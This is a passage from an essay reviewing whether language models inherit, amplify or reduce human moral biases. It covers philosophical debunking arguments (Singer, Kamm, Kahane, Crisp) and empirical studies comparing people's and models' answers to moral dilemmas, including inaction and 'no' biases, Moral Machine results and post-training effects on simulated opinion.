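Peter Singer asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin their clothes but put them in no danger. Almost everyone thinks they must save the child. For about the price of the clothes, they could save a child in a distant country by giving to a charity, and most people think this would be generous but not required. Yet most people also say that a child's distance from them makes no moral difference.

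If the two cases are alike in everything except distance, these three beliefs cannot all be true:

- *Near.* You must save the child in the pond.
- *Far.* You need not save the distant child.
- *Distance.* Distance makes no difference to whether you must save a child.

Singer gives up *Far* and concludes that people in rich countries must give much more than they do. But someone could also restore consistency by giving up *Near*, and then walk past both the pond and the charity's appeal.

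Another option is to give up *Distance*. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the pond and the charity differ in too many ways to test whether distance matters. For example, many other people could help the distant child, and there will be another child in need after that one. She constructs pairs of cases in which only distance changes. In one pair, a traveller is the only person who can save a child, by putting money into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The child is nearby in one case and far away in the other. Kamm thinks the duty to the nearby child is stronger. She suggests that this may be because people who are free to give their own lives and projects special weight also have a special responsibility for what happens around them.

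Kamm's position is consistent, and her cases remove many of the complications in Singer's. But her cases still rely on an intuition about nearby children, and that intuition could be the distortion in question. Her conclusion also does not establish *Far*, because a weaker duty is still a duty, particularly when a small sum would save a life.

A simple calculation shows what a model might do with the conflict. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 95, 80 and 60 per cent for *Near*, *Far* and *Distance*, because that is how often writers support them, and treats the three as independent. It then learns that exactly one is false.

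| Belief given up | Weight | Probability that this is the false one |
|---|---|---|
| *Near* | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024 | 5% |
| *Far* | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.114 | 26% |
| *Distance* | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.304 | 69% |

The model would probably reach Kamm's conclusion that distance matters. Its confidence in *Far*, which Singer regards as the mistake, would fall only from 80 per cent to 74. The contradiction shows that one of the beliefs is false, but which one the model rejects depends on which had the least support among writers. If a bias explains why so many people accept *Far*, the same bias makes the model less likely to reject it.

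A debunking argument might break the tie. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could seldom help anyone far away, so there was little selection for caring about distant strangers. Singer's supporters can use this to cast doubt on *Far*. But the urge to rescue a child in front of us probably has an evolutionary explanation too, and if that casts doubt on *Near*, Singer's argument loses its starting point.

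### Distortions that survive a consistency check

Checking for consistency can expose a distortion only if the distortion conflicts with something else the person or model believes. We can call such distortions incoherent, and call those that fit with the rest of the person's or model's beliefs coherent.

Favouring one's own species can conflict with the reasons given for it. Suppose a model judges that a human life matters more than a pig's because humans are more intelligent. It also judges that the life of a newborn baby, or of an adult with a severe mental disability, matters more than a pig's, even when the pig is at least as intelligent. The second judgement conflicts with the reason the model gave for the first, and a user could point this out.

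The model could respond by caring more about pigs. It could also drop the appeal to intelligence and hold that humans matter more simply because they are human. That principle applies equally to babies, disabled adults and everyone else, so comparing cases will not reveal a contradiction. If the preference for humans is a mistake, the model has become more consistent without changing its verdicts about pigs, and those verdicts now rest on a principle that is much harder to challenge than the appeal to intelligence.

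A shared error that inflates every family duty equally would survive in the same way. Inherited distortions may often be this consistent, because people have had a long time to remove the obvious conflicts. A society that has favoured its own members for centuries will usually have developed religious, legal and philosophical support for the preference, and a model learns these too.

### Street's objection and the appeal to reason

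Philosophers usually test moral beliefs by comparing general principles with judgements about cases and revising both until they agree, a method called reflective equilibrium. Street's objection that people can assess contaminated moral judgements only with other contaminated ones applies to this method. If natural selection has pushed most of the judgements in the same direction, making them agree will remove the exceptions and leave the distortion in place. A language model that revises its answers by checking them against one another has the same problem, because both the answers and the standards it uses to check them come from human writing.

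The objection depends on how much of our moral judgement is distorted. If evolution distorted some judgements and left others alone, the sound ones could correct the rest, provided we could tell them apart. Even one secure principle might be enough, just as a single established fact can let a detective expose witnesses' false story.

Universal benevolence is such a principle, according to de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. It holds that the good of any one individual matters no more, from an impartial point of view, than the good of any other. As Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, points out, they defend the objectivity of a particular moral judgement. Their argument has four steps:

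1. Natural selection can explain why people favour themselves and their families.
2. It cannot explain belief in universal benevolence, because ancestors who acted on that belief would have helped strangers at their own descendants' expense.
3. It did favour a general ability to reason, which was useful for many purposes, and this ability also lets people grasp truths that never helped anyone to survive.
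4. Belief in universal benevolence can therefore come from reason, while belief in partiality loses its support.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer draw on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was responding to Darwin's suggestion that if people lived like bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick thought this might cast doubt on the particular duties of common sense but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence. He also denied that parents self-evidently owe more to their own children than to others whose happiness equally depends on them. As further evidence, de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers, who seem to have arrived at similar principles.

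If they are right, consistency could correct the inherited view about parents. A model could hold universal benevolence fixed and reject the partial judgement because the two conflict. A model able to reason might reach the principle without relying on what most people think, but this would be hard to confirm. The training text includes work by Sidgwick and Singer, so a model that states their principle may only be repeating them.

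Kahane (2014) replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the argument is self-defeating even if its claims about evolution are correct. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To guide action, it needs a further belief, something like the belief that suffering is bad. Yet few moral beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. Selection could not even have favoured self-interest without some such belief, because wanting what is good for oneself doesn't affect behaviour until one has a view of what that is.

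Kahane therefore presents a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and without that belief universal benevolence gives no guidance about what to promote or prevent. If the belief about suffering can be defended, the same defence should be available for partiality. Someone might say that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, but many people say that their belief in special duties to their children also survives reflection. Third-factor replies assume that pain is bad, but a defender of partiality could similarly assume that parents have special duties. Giving up moral realism would protect both beliefs from the evolutionary argument.

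Concluding that all views about well-being are equally discredited would not justify carrying on as before. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they think he is great only because someone brainwashed them, they should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest. The views of the good life most likely to escape an evolutionary explanation are also very strange, such as devotion to celibate contemplation or an ideal of greatness that welcomes pain. Few utilitarians would want to combine universal benevolence with such views.

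One reply is that we know pain is bad by feeling it, whatever evolution has led us to believe. Kahane doubts this, because being aware of a pain is not the same as being aware that it is objectively bad. Even if the reply works for humans, a language model may not feel anything, in which case it would have to rely on people's word that pain is bad.

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp, 2025), which shares its title with the article it discusses, raises different doubts. Crisp argues that natural selection should have favoured concern for both oneself and one's relatives, so it explains pure selfishness no better than pure impartiality. A complete egoist could therefore claim to have reached egoism through reason too. Crisp also suspects that most rational people would reject Sidgwick's claim about parents, and observes that the religious traditions mostly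 base their duties on roles and reciprocity, which is very different from utilitarianism.

He does think we cannot deny a weaker principle, on which we have some reason to bring about as much happiness as possible, other things being equal. To test this, he asks us to choose between two acts that differ only in how much happiness they produce. If both would cause the same injustice, for example, it would be irrational to choose the one that produces less happiness. But the principle is hard to dispute because "other things being equal" allows special duties to outweigh overall happiness. A model could therefore accept it without changing its judgements about parents. Correcting partiality would require the stronger version, which people do dispute.

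Crisp now favours suspending judgement when equally competent philosophers disagree. A model that did the same would stop giving a firm answer about parents, which might be sensible, but it would not have found the right answer.

### Whether removing a bias improves judgement

Instead of relying on consistency, a developer might look for a known bias and remove it. But "bias" can mean several things. Kelly points out that a psychological mechanism can efficiently do what it evolved to do while producing results that we judge immoral. His examples include favouritism towards relatives and one's own group. Other mechanisms work clumsily but produce good results. We therefore cannot tell from how well a tendency performs its function whether we would judge better without it.

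Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, apply a similar point to language models. They imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one person instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would keep going. Removing the bias would make it turn, but that isn't neutral either, because someone has decided that killing one person is better than letting the car hit three. Before correcting omission bias, a developer has to decide whether the difference between acting and failing to act matters morally.

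They extend this doubt to framing, where people prefer a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to one described as having a 10 per cent death rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Their case is weaker here. If the two descriptions convey the same information, at least one of the differing responses must be mistaken, and we can know this without settling any moral question. They reply that a doctor may have a reason for choosing a hopeful description, given the other treatments available. That is true, but a patient who learns something from the doctor's choice of words has received extra information, so responding differently may not be a bias.

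Even removing a real bias can make a model's judgements worse if another bias was offsetting it. Suppose again that the correct answer to how strongly parents should favour their own child is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Human writing pushes a model's answer up by 15 points, and raters who like even-handed answers push it down by 10, so the model answers 35. A developer who noticed only the raters' influence and removed it would move the answer to 45, which is 15 points from the correct answer instead of 5.

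## Experiments that give people and models the same moral dilemmas

Researchers can test whether and how a particular human bias carries over to models by giving people and models the same dilemmas and comparing their answers. The best-known comparison is Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), a series of four studies. In these studies, models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not.

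### Inaction and the word "no"

In the first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Thirteen dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, in which one person's interests conflict with the group's, such as whether to save water during a drought.

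In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

A preference for inaction can look like a preference for an outcome. A model that advises a country not to legalise assisted suicide may be against assisted suicide, or it may be against changing the law. We can distinguish the two by also asking about a country where assisted suicide is legal and the government is considering a ban. A model that opposes assisted suicide will support the ban, while one that prefers inaction will oppose it.

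But a model that says "no" to both proposals may just tend to say "no", so the wording of the question has to vary as well. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. We can add a second situation, in which the call hasn't started and you are sitting with your roommate. Two wordings for each situation make four questions, and each kind of respondent gives a different set of answers to them.

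| Question | Always wants to help | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave it to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |

The second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models still preferred inaction, and they were also biased towards answering "no". Most models changed their advice when the question switched to the opposite wording.

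In the third study, 491 people and the models judged everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases. 404 Media reports that reversing the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. In the four models, the shift ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The models seem more altruistic than people only when altruism requires no action. On questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that benefits many people, 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it meant carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average. If half the questions were of each kind, models would choose the altruistic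 option about 75 per cent of the time overall, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

These figures also complicate the claim that models amplify a human bias. On these questions people showed hardly any preference for inaction, and Dolan reports the same for people in the Reddit study. The models may therefore have exaggerated a human tendency in the first set of dilemmas and extended it to everyday situations where people barely show it.

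In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune a model to be a chatbot. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, its results suggest that the cause is the kind of fine-tuning.

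This result does not fit well with the simplest account of inheritance, in which a model learns the preference for inaction from human text and later training strengthens it, because the base model should then already have had the preference. The human bias could still have entered through raters who liked cautious answers. Raters who compare answers to one question also can't see that the model would contradict itself if someone reversed the question. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the base model may have shown little bias because it answered erratically.

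### Separating a verdict from the way a model gives it

The bias towards "no" seems to have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and found that they leaned towards "no", even where "no" expressed agreement. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar negative bias when models had to choose between two answers instead of using a continuous scale. The bias appeared when they judged statements about values and also the sentiment of a text, which is not a moral task.

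Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested three possible sources of the bias. When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve?", it rejects the proposal, uses the word "no" and usually picks the option printed last. Any of these could explain the answer. Huang varied them separately in more than 1.35 million trials with ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues.

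The basic calculation compares two questions. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model favours the greater good when "yes" expresses that choice, and *p*₋ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses it. Then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Suppose a model says "yes" 5 per cent of the time when asked whether it approves of breaking a promise to save lives, and "no" 96 per cent of the time when asked whether it opposes this. Its stance is 0.01, which is almost neutral, and its pull is −0.91, close to the strongest possible pull towards "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was firmly against breaking the promise.

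Huang measured a pull of −0.91 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode switched off. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position on the page. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject the proposal itself. GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, had a pull of only −0.08 and would have passed the usual test. But with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. The usual test can't detect this because one of the two options always affirms the proposition in the question.

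Cheung and colleagues' result therefore does not show that models in general tend to answer "no". All 23 combinations of model and settings that Huang tested had some bias of this kind, but its source and direction varied, and newer models were not consistently better. Reasoning before answering reduced some of the largest effects and left others in place. Huang did not measure the preference for inaction, so we can't tell from this study whether it persists in these newer models. *OMIT the Action* examines that preference directly.

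### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an experiment that asked the public what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The groups differed in features such as age, sex, number and whether they were humans or pets. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave dilemmas of the same kind to 52 models, mostly 10,000 or 50,000 per model, and compared their answers with the original human data.

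The measure they used, the average marginal component effect, is the change in the probability of sparing a group when one feature changes. People's score of 0.6 for species means that they were 60 percentage points more likely to spare humans than pets, for example 80 per cent against 20. A negative score means the opposite preference. GPT-4 differed from people as follows:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
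|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Larger groups over smaller | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| People obeying the law over people breaking it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's choices favoured the same side as people's in every row but the last, and by a wider margin. Many other models also favoured humans and larger groups. GPT-4o's results were within 0.1 of people's on sex and numbers, but more extreme on species and the law.

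Majority pull could explain much of this. If 80 per cent of people spare the humans and a model always gives the most common answer, the model will score 1 where people score 0.6. The same process could turn people's slight preference for sparing women into a larger one in the model. If this explanation is right, GPT-4's answers are more uniform than people's, but they don't show that it values animals less than a typical person does.

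Majority pull cannot explain preferences that shrank or reversed. People scored 0.5 for sparing the young over the elderly, while GPT-4o scored 0.2 and the later versions of GPT-3.5 scored about zero. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred to spare people of lower social status, scoring −0.3 where people scored 0.3, and less fit people, scoring about −0.5. Post-training against discrimination might produce results like these, but it would be odd for such training to leave GPT-4 with a stronger preference for sparing women than people have.

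### Answers that change with the labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, challenge the method behind these results. They examined an earlier Moral Machine study by Takemoto, which asked four models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The larger study kept Takemoto's prompts and included the earlier results.

Oh and Demberg first reproduced the result for one of the four, Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. When they kept the original labels but swapped the scenarios, the model strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever it contained. They found that small changes to the prompt could easily disturb the preferences of every model they tested.

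They also found that the scenarios were unbalanced, with some features appearing more often under one label than the other. A habit of choosing one label can then look like a moral preference. Suppose a model always picks the option labelled "Case 1", and a share *s* of the scenarios have that option spare the humans and not the pets. The model spares the humans with probability *s* and the pets with probability 1 − *s*, so its score for species is

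*s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

If the share is 55 per cent, the model appears to have a preference of 0.1 for humans, even though it ignores who dies. An apparent preference of 0.9 would require a share of 95 per cent. Label habits could therefore explain many of the small preferences, but probably not GPT-4's preference for humans over pets. Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios support this distinction, since some models had no significant preference on several features and were choosing at random.

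Refusals can also skew the results. About a fifth of Llama 2's answers in the replication were invalid and were left out of the analysis. With the altered prompts, the invalid answers were typically statements that the model could not choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle. If a model refuses mainly when the choice is hardest, analysing only its valid answers will make it look more decisive than it is.

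Giving people and models identical questions does not remove these problems. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier research. This made the comparison direct, but a habit of choosing the first option affects the model's answer even if it doesn't affect people's, so the researchers also checked for position and label effects.

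### Fragile verdicts on everyday conflicts

How someone tells a story can affect models' verdicts even more than labels do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as Cheung and colleagues. They had another model rewrite each one without changing the underlying conflict, and collected 129,156 verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

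Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is about what we would expect from chance, since the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 per cent of the time when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a reader might trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending their own behaviour. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models use the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation.

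The instructions affected the models' verdicts most. In a smaller test of 1,200 cases, the researchers asked for a verdict before an explanation, asked for it after one, or gave the dilemma with no instructions. The verdicts from the two structured formats matched in only 67.6 per cent of cases, and those from all three formats matched in only 35.7 per cent. Verdicts changed most in cases where the models were already inconsistent, particularly those where they had blamed nobody.

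The study shows that one verdict on one version of a dilemma is poor evidence of a model's moral view. No comparison group of people judged the rewritten stories, so the study doesn't show that models' verdicts change more easily than people's.

### Which results survive

Cheung and colleagues' finding that models favour inaction is fairly well supported. They found this bias in three studies, using dilemmas from two sources. They also reversed the wording of the questions, so a model that simply followed the wording would not favour inaction on average across both versions. The size of the bias is less certain, and they measured it in models that developers have since replaced.

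The bias towards "no" also holds up, in the sense that it is itself an effect of changes in wording. But Huang's results show that it is one of several response habits that differ between models, rather than a general tendency. In the Moral Machine study, the strong preferences for humans and for larger groups are the most secure results. I would put little weight on small differences between people and a model on a single feature.

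Newer models have more stable moral views than Oh and Demberg's tests might suggest. Huang asked models to rate each option on scales that varied in range, direction and wording, and their relative judgements of the dilemmas were largely consistent. Huang also asked 21 of the model configurations to state a decision in their own words. In 97.5 per cent of cases, two other models agreed that the answer committed to one of the options. These decisions correlated strongly with the models' ratings (median 0.87). A researcher who wants to know whether a model thinks parents owe more to their own child would therefore do better to ask for ratings or an open answer than for a single "yes" or "no".

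### Loyalty, authority and sanctity

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour were, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The descriptions came from a survey of Americans published in 2015. The survey follows moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. One loyalty example is an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A sanctity example is a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner.

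Models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty. If group loyalty and disgust-based condemnation are distortions, the models show them somewhat less than people do.

Kirgis reduced each model's ratings to two dimensions and found that, for almost every developer, newer and more capable models lay further from the human average than older and smaller ones. The newer models' ratings gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the human average. The pattern comes from a chart of 21 models and one human sample, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

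The trend seems to contradict bin Ahmad and Takemoto, who found that larger open-source models made choices closer to people's. The two studies may have measured different effects. The smallest models in their Moral Machine study had only one or two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a model that chooses almost at random will start to choose more like people as soon as it can follow the scenario. Kirgis mainly compared models that were already capable, and differences in post-training may matter more among those.

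The age of the human survey may also explain part of the gap. Public opinion can change over a decade, and a model trained on recent writing might match Americans' current views better than the views they held when surveyed. Why loyalty stands out is also unclear, but Kirgis suggests that it often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train models to value. In that case, a lower rating for loyalty would not show that the model had become more impartial.

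### Partiality to species, family and group

The Moral Machine study provides the best comparison between models and people on how they treat different species. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and all the Gemini models scored above 0.7, while people scored 0.6. Scores for later versions of GPT-3.5 fell from 0.7 to 0.2. A high score could mean giving little weight to animals' interests, or giving them considerable weight but always putting humans first. We would need dilemmas that set a small harm to a human against a large harm to an animal to distinguish these possibilities.

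There is much less evidence about family. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* adapts a utilitarianism scale that psychologists had tested on people, reduces known response biases and expands the set of statements tenfold. One statement is about caring equally for everyone on the planet, but someone might reject it out of attachment to their friends or country rather than their family. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* comes closer, finding that many models' judgements change less than people's when someone breaks the law for a parent instead of a stranger. Neither paper measures the extent to which models judge that parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's.

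Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models' preferences between social groups in 50,400 trials, using four kinds of dilemma in which the people differed in legally protected characteristics. All the models had significant biases, and the open-source ones had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. These preferences are hard to interpret as in-group partiality, which means favouring one's own group, because it is unclear which group a language model belongs to. A better test would be to tell the model which group the user belongs to and see whether its advice shifts in that group's favour. For now, Kirgis's loyalty ratings are a more relevant comparison with people, although they measure disapproval of disloyalty rather than favouritism towards insiders.

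### Sorting the findings

No single outcome fits all these results, even within one model.

| Outcome | Finding | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | GPT-4o is close to people on numbers and sex (bin Ahmad and Takemoto) | Small preferences depend on labels and order |
| Preserved | Older GPT-3.5 models show the human difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas (*A moral Turing test*) | The dilemmas were already famous |
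| Amplified | Preference for inaction (Cheung and colleagues) | The base model did not show it |
| Amplified | GPT-4 prefers humans to pets more strongly (bin Ahmad and Takemoto) | Its answers may only be more uniform |
| Reduced | Concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity (Kirgis) | One human sample, from 2015 or earlier |
| Reduced | GPT-4o's preference for the young (bin Ahmad and Takemoto) | The prompts used one set of labels |
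| New to models | Large shifts when "yes" and "no" change places (Cheung and colleagues; Huang) | Direction varies from model to model |

*A moral Turing test* compared two GPT-3.5 models with 30 people and found that both the models and the people were more willing to sacrifice someone through an impersonal act, like pulling a switch, than through a personal one, like pushing them.

Reversals, such as GPT-4's slight preference for less fit people, are hard to classify. If favouring fit people is a mistake, training removed it and then introduced the opposite mistake.

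### What a match between people and models can show

Giving the same answer as people does not prove that a model inherited its view. A teacher who finds the same strange mistake in two exam papers will suspect copying, but a shared correct answer is much weaker evidence, because both pupils may have worked it out. Similarly, people and models might both prefer to save the larger group because it is the better choice. To use shared mistakes as evidence of inheritance, a researcher has to know which answers are mistakes, and people dispute this in ethics.

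A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. Many articles discuss the trolley problem and its variants, often reporting how most people respond. A model could reproduce the human pattern by repeating these articles, without having picked up the bias from ordinary moral writing. Huang accepts that models had probably encountered his dilemmas in training. Invented dilemmas reduce this risk, but a model may still recognise a familiar structure in a new story.

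A shared bias also doesn't have to be an evolved one. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars. Natural selection cannot have favoured a specific response to driverless cars, because our ancestors never encountered them. The bias might come from an older suspicion of unfamiliar agents, or from recent news coverage that people have read and models have been trained on. Agreement between people and models fits both explanations equally well.

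Differences between people's and models' answers also need careful interpretation, because the views of a survey sample may not match those in the training text. If people who value loyalty write less about it than people who criticise it, a model could reproduce the views in its training text perfectly and still appear to have filtered that value out.

Kirgis acknowledges that his design cannot show whether the differences he found arose during pretraining or after it. Models from the same developer tended to resemble one another, which he considers consistent with an effect of post-training. But developers also choose their own pretraining text, so the resemblance could have come from pretraining instead.

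## Evidence from training stages and internal representations

Kirgis compared finished models with people, so he could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself separates them much better. Both versions have learned from the same pretraining text, so if an answer changes after a training step, that step is probably responsible. Cheung and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale with versions of Llama 3.1. The method works only if the developer releases the intermediate versions. Researchers also have to present questions to a base model as text to complete, because it cannot take them in a chat format, and this change of format may itself affect the answers.

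### How training narrowed simulated opinion

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model through the training stages that turned it into Tulu 3, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. The test used 10,000 World Values Survey answers from people in twelve countries. For each answer, the model received a description of the respondent of about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and how traditional the person was. It then had to predict the number that person had chosen as their answer. The six survey questions included how important family is, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife.

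Accuracy is the share of answers that the model matched exactly. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, averaged over every combination of country and question. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people disagree as much as the real ones, and a ratio of 0 means they all give the same answer.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
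|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on written demonstrations | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, after further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The first step of post-training halved the spread and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. Training on survey answers raised accuracy much more but narrowed the spread again. For Nigeria the final ratio was 0.11, so the model gave nearly the same answers for 660 people.

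The base model did not reproduce public opinion accurately either. Its simulated people disagreed more than real people do, and it predicted answers less accurately than always guessing the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time. Some of the variety in its answers must have been noise. Yet its overall distribution of answers was closer to the human one than any other model Ziaei tested. The first step of post-training therefore probably removed both noise and real disagreement, but the spread ratio does not show how much of each.

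A ratio below 1 is not necessarily a fault, because Ziaei mostly recorded the model's single most likely answer, and two people who fit the same description often answer differently. A predictor that made the best possible estimate from each description would have a ratio of only about 0.31 on average. After survey training, the model's ratios for the Western countries were about twice what this predictor would have for the same countries. Its ratios for Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria were lower than the predictor's, so its answers there did not reflect some differences between people that the descriptions revealed.

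### Where the majority pull came from

A temperature of zero records only the model's most probable answer, which by itself causes some pull towards the majority answer. To test whether this explained the narrow spread, Ziaei raised the survey-trained model's temperature to 1. Any minority answers that still had a reasonable probability should have reappeared, but only 3.7 per cent of the answers changed, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had already put almost all the probability on one answer for each person.

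This test did not cover the version trained only on demonstrations, which showed the largest drop. So we can't tell how much of that drop came from a change in the model's probabilities and how much from recording only its top answer.

The drop came before training on preferences, which restored a little of the spread, even though the formulas for majority pull suggest that ratings are the main danger. Written demonstrations can also reduce the spread because they usually give one good answer to each question. Dierking and colleagues point out that when every question has a single target answer, the ideal result of this training is a model that gives that answer with certainty. The answer need not be the most common one among people, since the model is pulled towards whatever the writers of the demonstrations chose.

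Ziaei also produced majority pull in a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by giving higher rewards for answers that were more common among people in the country concerned. If 60 per cent of people choose one answer and 40 per cent choose another, the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0.67. The model therefore gets the most reward by always giving the first answer, not by reproducing the 60/40 split. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent and cut the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.21.

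### Simulating a respondent and giving a verdict

When asked whether wife-beating is justifiable, the survey-trained Tulu model and GPT-4o both answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), so the models misrepresented many Kenyans. But most readers will think "never justifiable" is the correct moral verdict, and a model that gave it only some of the time would be worse. Uniform answers may therefore be what we want when we ask for a model's own judgement, even though they make it poor at simulating a divided population.

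Ziaei tested only how models simulate people's views. The results show that post-training can make simulated answers to morally charged questions less varied, but they do not measure how it affects a model's own verdicts. A model could portray all Nigerians as having the same view of family and still give varied answers when someone asks what parents owe their children. It could also describe public disagreement accurately while always giving the same verdict itself.

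The two tasks may also interfere with each other. Ziaei thinks the models answered the question about wife-beating with the socially desirable answer instead of the one the respondent would have given. A further test on GPT-4o supports this. Ziaei asked the model to estimate how likely a given person was to choose each answer, then drew answers from those estimates. The spread ratio for this question rose from 0 to 1.02, so the model could represent disagreement that its direct answers did not show. However, overall accuracy fell by about 12 points, and simulated people disagreed twice as much as real people about the importance of family.

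### Whether a prompt can bring back a lost view

Dierking and colleagues studied models' own choices. They trained models to take one side of a cultural disagreement and measured what happened to the other side. Each question described an everyday decision between two reasonable options that expressed opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For individualism, for example, one option put personal choice first and the other the group.

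The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each value, which made twelve copies per model. They kept back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. As training went on, they measured three things:

- *Default.* Which option the model chose when the question did not mention a perspective.
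- *Steering.* Whether it chose the option that fitted a stated principle when told to follow that principle.
- *Recognition.* Whether it could identify the option that fitted the principle.

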